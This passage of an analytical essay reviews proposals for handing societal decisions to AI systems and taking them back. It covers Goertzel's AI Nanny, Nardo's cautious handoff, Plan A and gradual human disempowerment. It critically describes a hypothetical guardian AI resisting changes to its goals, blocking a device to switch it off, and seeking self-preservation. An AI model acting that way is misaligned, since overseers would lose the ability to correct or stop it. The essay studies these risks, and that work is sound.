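An AI might also return decisions without being asked. As further reasons, Nardo suggests that the AIs might decide that humans had handed over power without broad enough agreement, or had exaggerated the dangers that led them to do so. Even a misaligned AI might hand power back if it was honest about being misaligned.

Nardo expects many people to be busy after a handoff, advising AIs on subjects the AIs haven't mastered and telling them what humans value. The commenter who warned that reviewing is poor practice for deciding thinks this work wouldn't be enough to preserve human judgment, because people would first hand over the most expensive decisions, which are the ones that develop it. If the AIs performed well, no crisis would expose the loss, and keeping people in practice would look like a waste of money. The institutions could still formally exist after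 their staff had lost the ability to run them.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that delegation alone doesn't amount to permanent disempowerment, because humans may still have effective decision rights, ways to replace the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement. One also has to show that people have lost every realistic way to restore their influence. Anthropic's index, for example, measures how much work people have delegated, not whether they could take it back. If the commenter is right, people's ability to restore their influence also depends on whether they are still competent to do the work.

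The medical studies disagree about how quickly people lose skills when they work with AI, and the doctors in them still did some procedures without it. A council could get better evidence by making a small share of real decisions on its own. If it decided 5 percent of cases without seeing the AI's answer, and its error rate on those cases was 10 percentage points higher than the AI's, the overall error rate would rise by only half a percentage point. That increase seems worth accepting to know whether the council could still take back the decisions it has handed to the AI, as long as none of the practice cases could lead to a catastrophe.

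Handback would also leave the timing to the AI. The legal process that Bentham's Bulldog suggests would let humans choose when to take powers back, but only if the AI obeyed it. To be sure of regaining its powers, a council would need competent staff and a way to enforce its decision.

### Limits on an AI's mandate

The computer scientist Ben Goertzel made an early proposal for a temporary AI guardian in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). He imagined an AI about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. It would prevent dangerous technologies from developing while humans worked out how to create a much more powerful AI safely, and it would help end disease and scarcity.

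Goertzel would protect human authority mainly by giving the AI a strong inhibition against actions whose results a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about them in advance. People would not actually vote, so the AI would have to predict their opposition, and an error in its prediction would weaken the protection without anyone noticing. The inhibition would not protect a minority, even if the minority was right.

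The mandate would also have the AI prevent the development of technologies that threatened its ability to carry out its other goals. This part too could expand almost without limit, and might cover a new device for switching the AI off. The AI would also resist changes to its goals, so people who discovered a mistake in the mandate might be unable to fix it. Goertzel wants the AI to stay open to suggestions that it has misinterpreted its goals, but admits that it could misinterpret that instruction too. He answers only "Oops" to the objection that humans might discover a fatal flaw soon after switching the AI on and be unable to undo their mistake.

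He is more confident that the AI wouldn't seek power for itself. He says Omohundro's arguments about self-preservation apply mainly to AIs competing with others of similar strength, and this AI would have no such rivals. That reply seems weak. Even with no rival AI, Omohundro's chess-playing robot resists being switched off because it can't win games while it is off.

Other writers doubt that an AI nanny would be much easier to build than the AI it was supposed to give people time to develop. According to *Nanny AI*, a short reference entry, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that building a safe nanny would require solving most of the same problems. *First human upload as AI Nanny* objects that such a nanny would still be superintelligent and hard to control, and looks for a simpler guardian that would be more like humans.

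Plan A relies more on delay. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a cautious decade in which people solve alignment, spread the technology's power widely and keep the process reversible, before superintelligence arrives in 2040. But one of the plan's authors writes in a discussion of *AI 2040* that by the epilogue "we should mostly be handing off to the AIs". The same author agrees that making AIs good enough at philosophy for this may be very difficult, and wishes the team had thought about it more carefully. The plan's fullest treatment of handoff was written for Plan C, a version with much less time to prepare.

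Kokotajlo and Greenblatt co-wrote *AI 2040* with four other named authors, so the plan isn't independent support for their views. Under the plan, only 8 percent of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, so most citizens could lose their leverage as workers several years before the main handoff, a problem Kulveit and colleagues would recognize. Whether citizens could still reverse the process would depend heavily on how well the plan had spread power by other means.

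Nardo expects a narrower mandate after a successful handoff. The AIs would remain at roughly human intelligence, avoid extreme economic growth, and limit themselves to urgent tasks such as stopping a hostile superintelligence or preventing a coup. The proposals differ most in how the AI's period of authority would end:

| Proposal | Main limits on the AI | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Goertzel's AI Nanny | No actions a strong majority would oppose; no rapid growth in its own intelligence | It gives control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years |
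| Nardo's cautious handoff | Urgent tasks only; roughly human intelligence | It may return decisions to humans |
| Plan A | No superintelligence until 2040 | Humans mostly hand decisions to AIs |
| Bentham's Bulldog's division | No authority over the solar system | AIs keep control of the rest, though humans could reverse an early handoff |

Goertzel compares his AI to a nanny who leaves when the children have grown up, but in his plan the nanny hands over to a more intelligent guardian rather than to humans. If humans haven't solved the hard problems after 200 years, he suggests running the nanny again. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), a later journal article, also considers a nanny that holds off superintelligence forever. A time limit therefore returns authority to humans only if the mandate specifies who receives it and that party is ready.

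### Disagreements that evidence could settle

Some of these disputes are about facts. Researchers could measure whether checking each new generation of AI takes fewer resources over time, which would help decide between critics and defenders of the gradual disempowerment argument. They could let AIs help design successors and test whether the successors accept correction more readily. They could also track how well people can do delegated work unaided after several years.

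Another factual question is whether other people can verify what an AI will do. Nardo thinks AIs might negotiate a slowdown more easily than humans because others could inspect their code. A commenter objects that developers grow today's AIs through training instead of writing them, and that even the AIs can't interpret their own inner workings. Kokotajlo's idea of using AIs to keep promises between governments would become much more practical if people could interpret those workings.

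People also disagree about whether anyone would notice a handoff while it was happening. Bentham's Bulldog expects even a gradual handoff to require some visible decisions, such as giving AIs control of the legal system. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process in which many small, reasonable choices add up to a loss of human influence. If Bentham's Bulldog is right, a veto over a few major decisions might stop the handoff.

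Evidence can't settle what people ought to preserve. Suppose that in 2060 AIs make nearly every important decision, people are rich and safe, and a human council could still overrule the AIs but never has. Bentham's Bulldog would probably be pleased, as long as the AIs had found good answers to moral questions. Greenblatt and Stastny could accept this arrangement for decisions about managing dangers, but not for long-run questions of value. Kulveit and colleagues would count people's inability to direct the economy as an enormous loss, even if nobody was poorer.

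Some claims that sound factual also depend on these values. When Bentham's Bulldog says that a human veto would make decisions worse, "worse" means less morally correct. Someone who thinks people have a right to govern themselves could agree that the AI's decisions were better and still want the veto. The people drafting an agreement would therefore have to say which decisions humans should keep even if they make them badly, because they can't determine that from the AI's track record.
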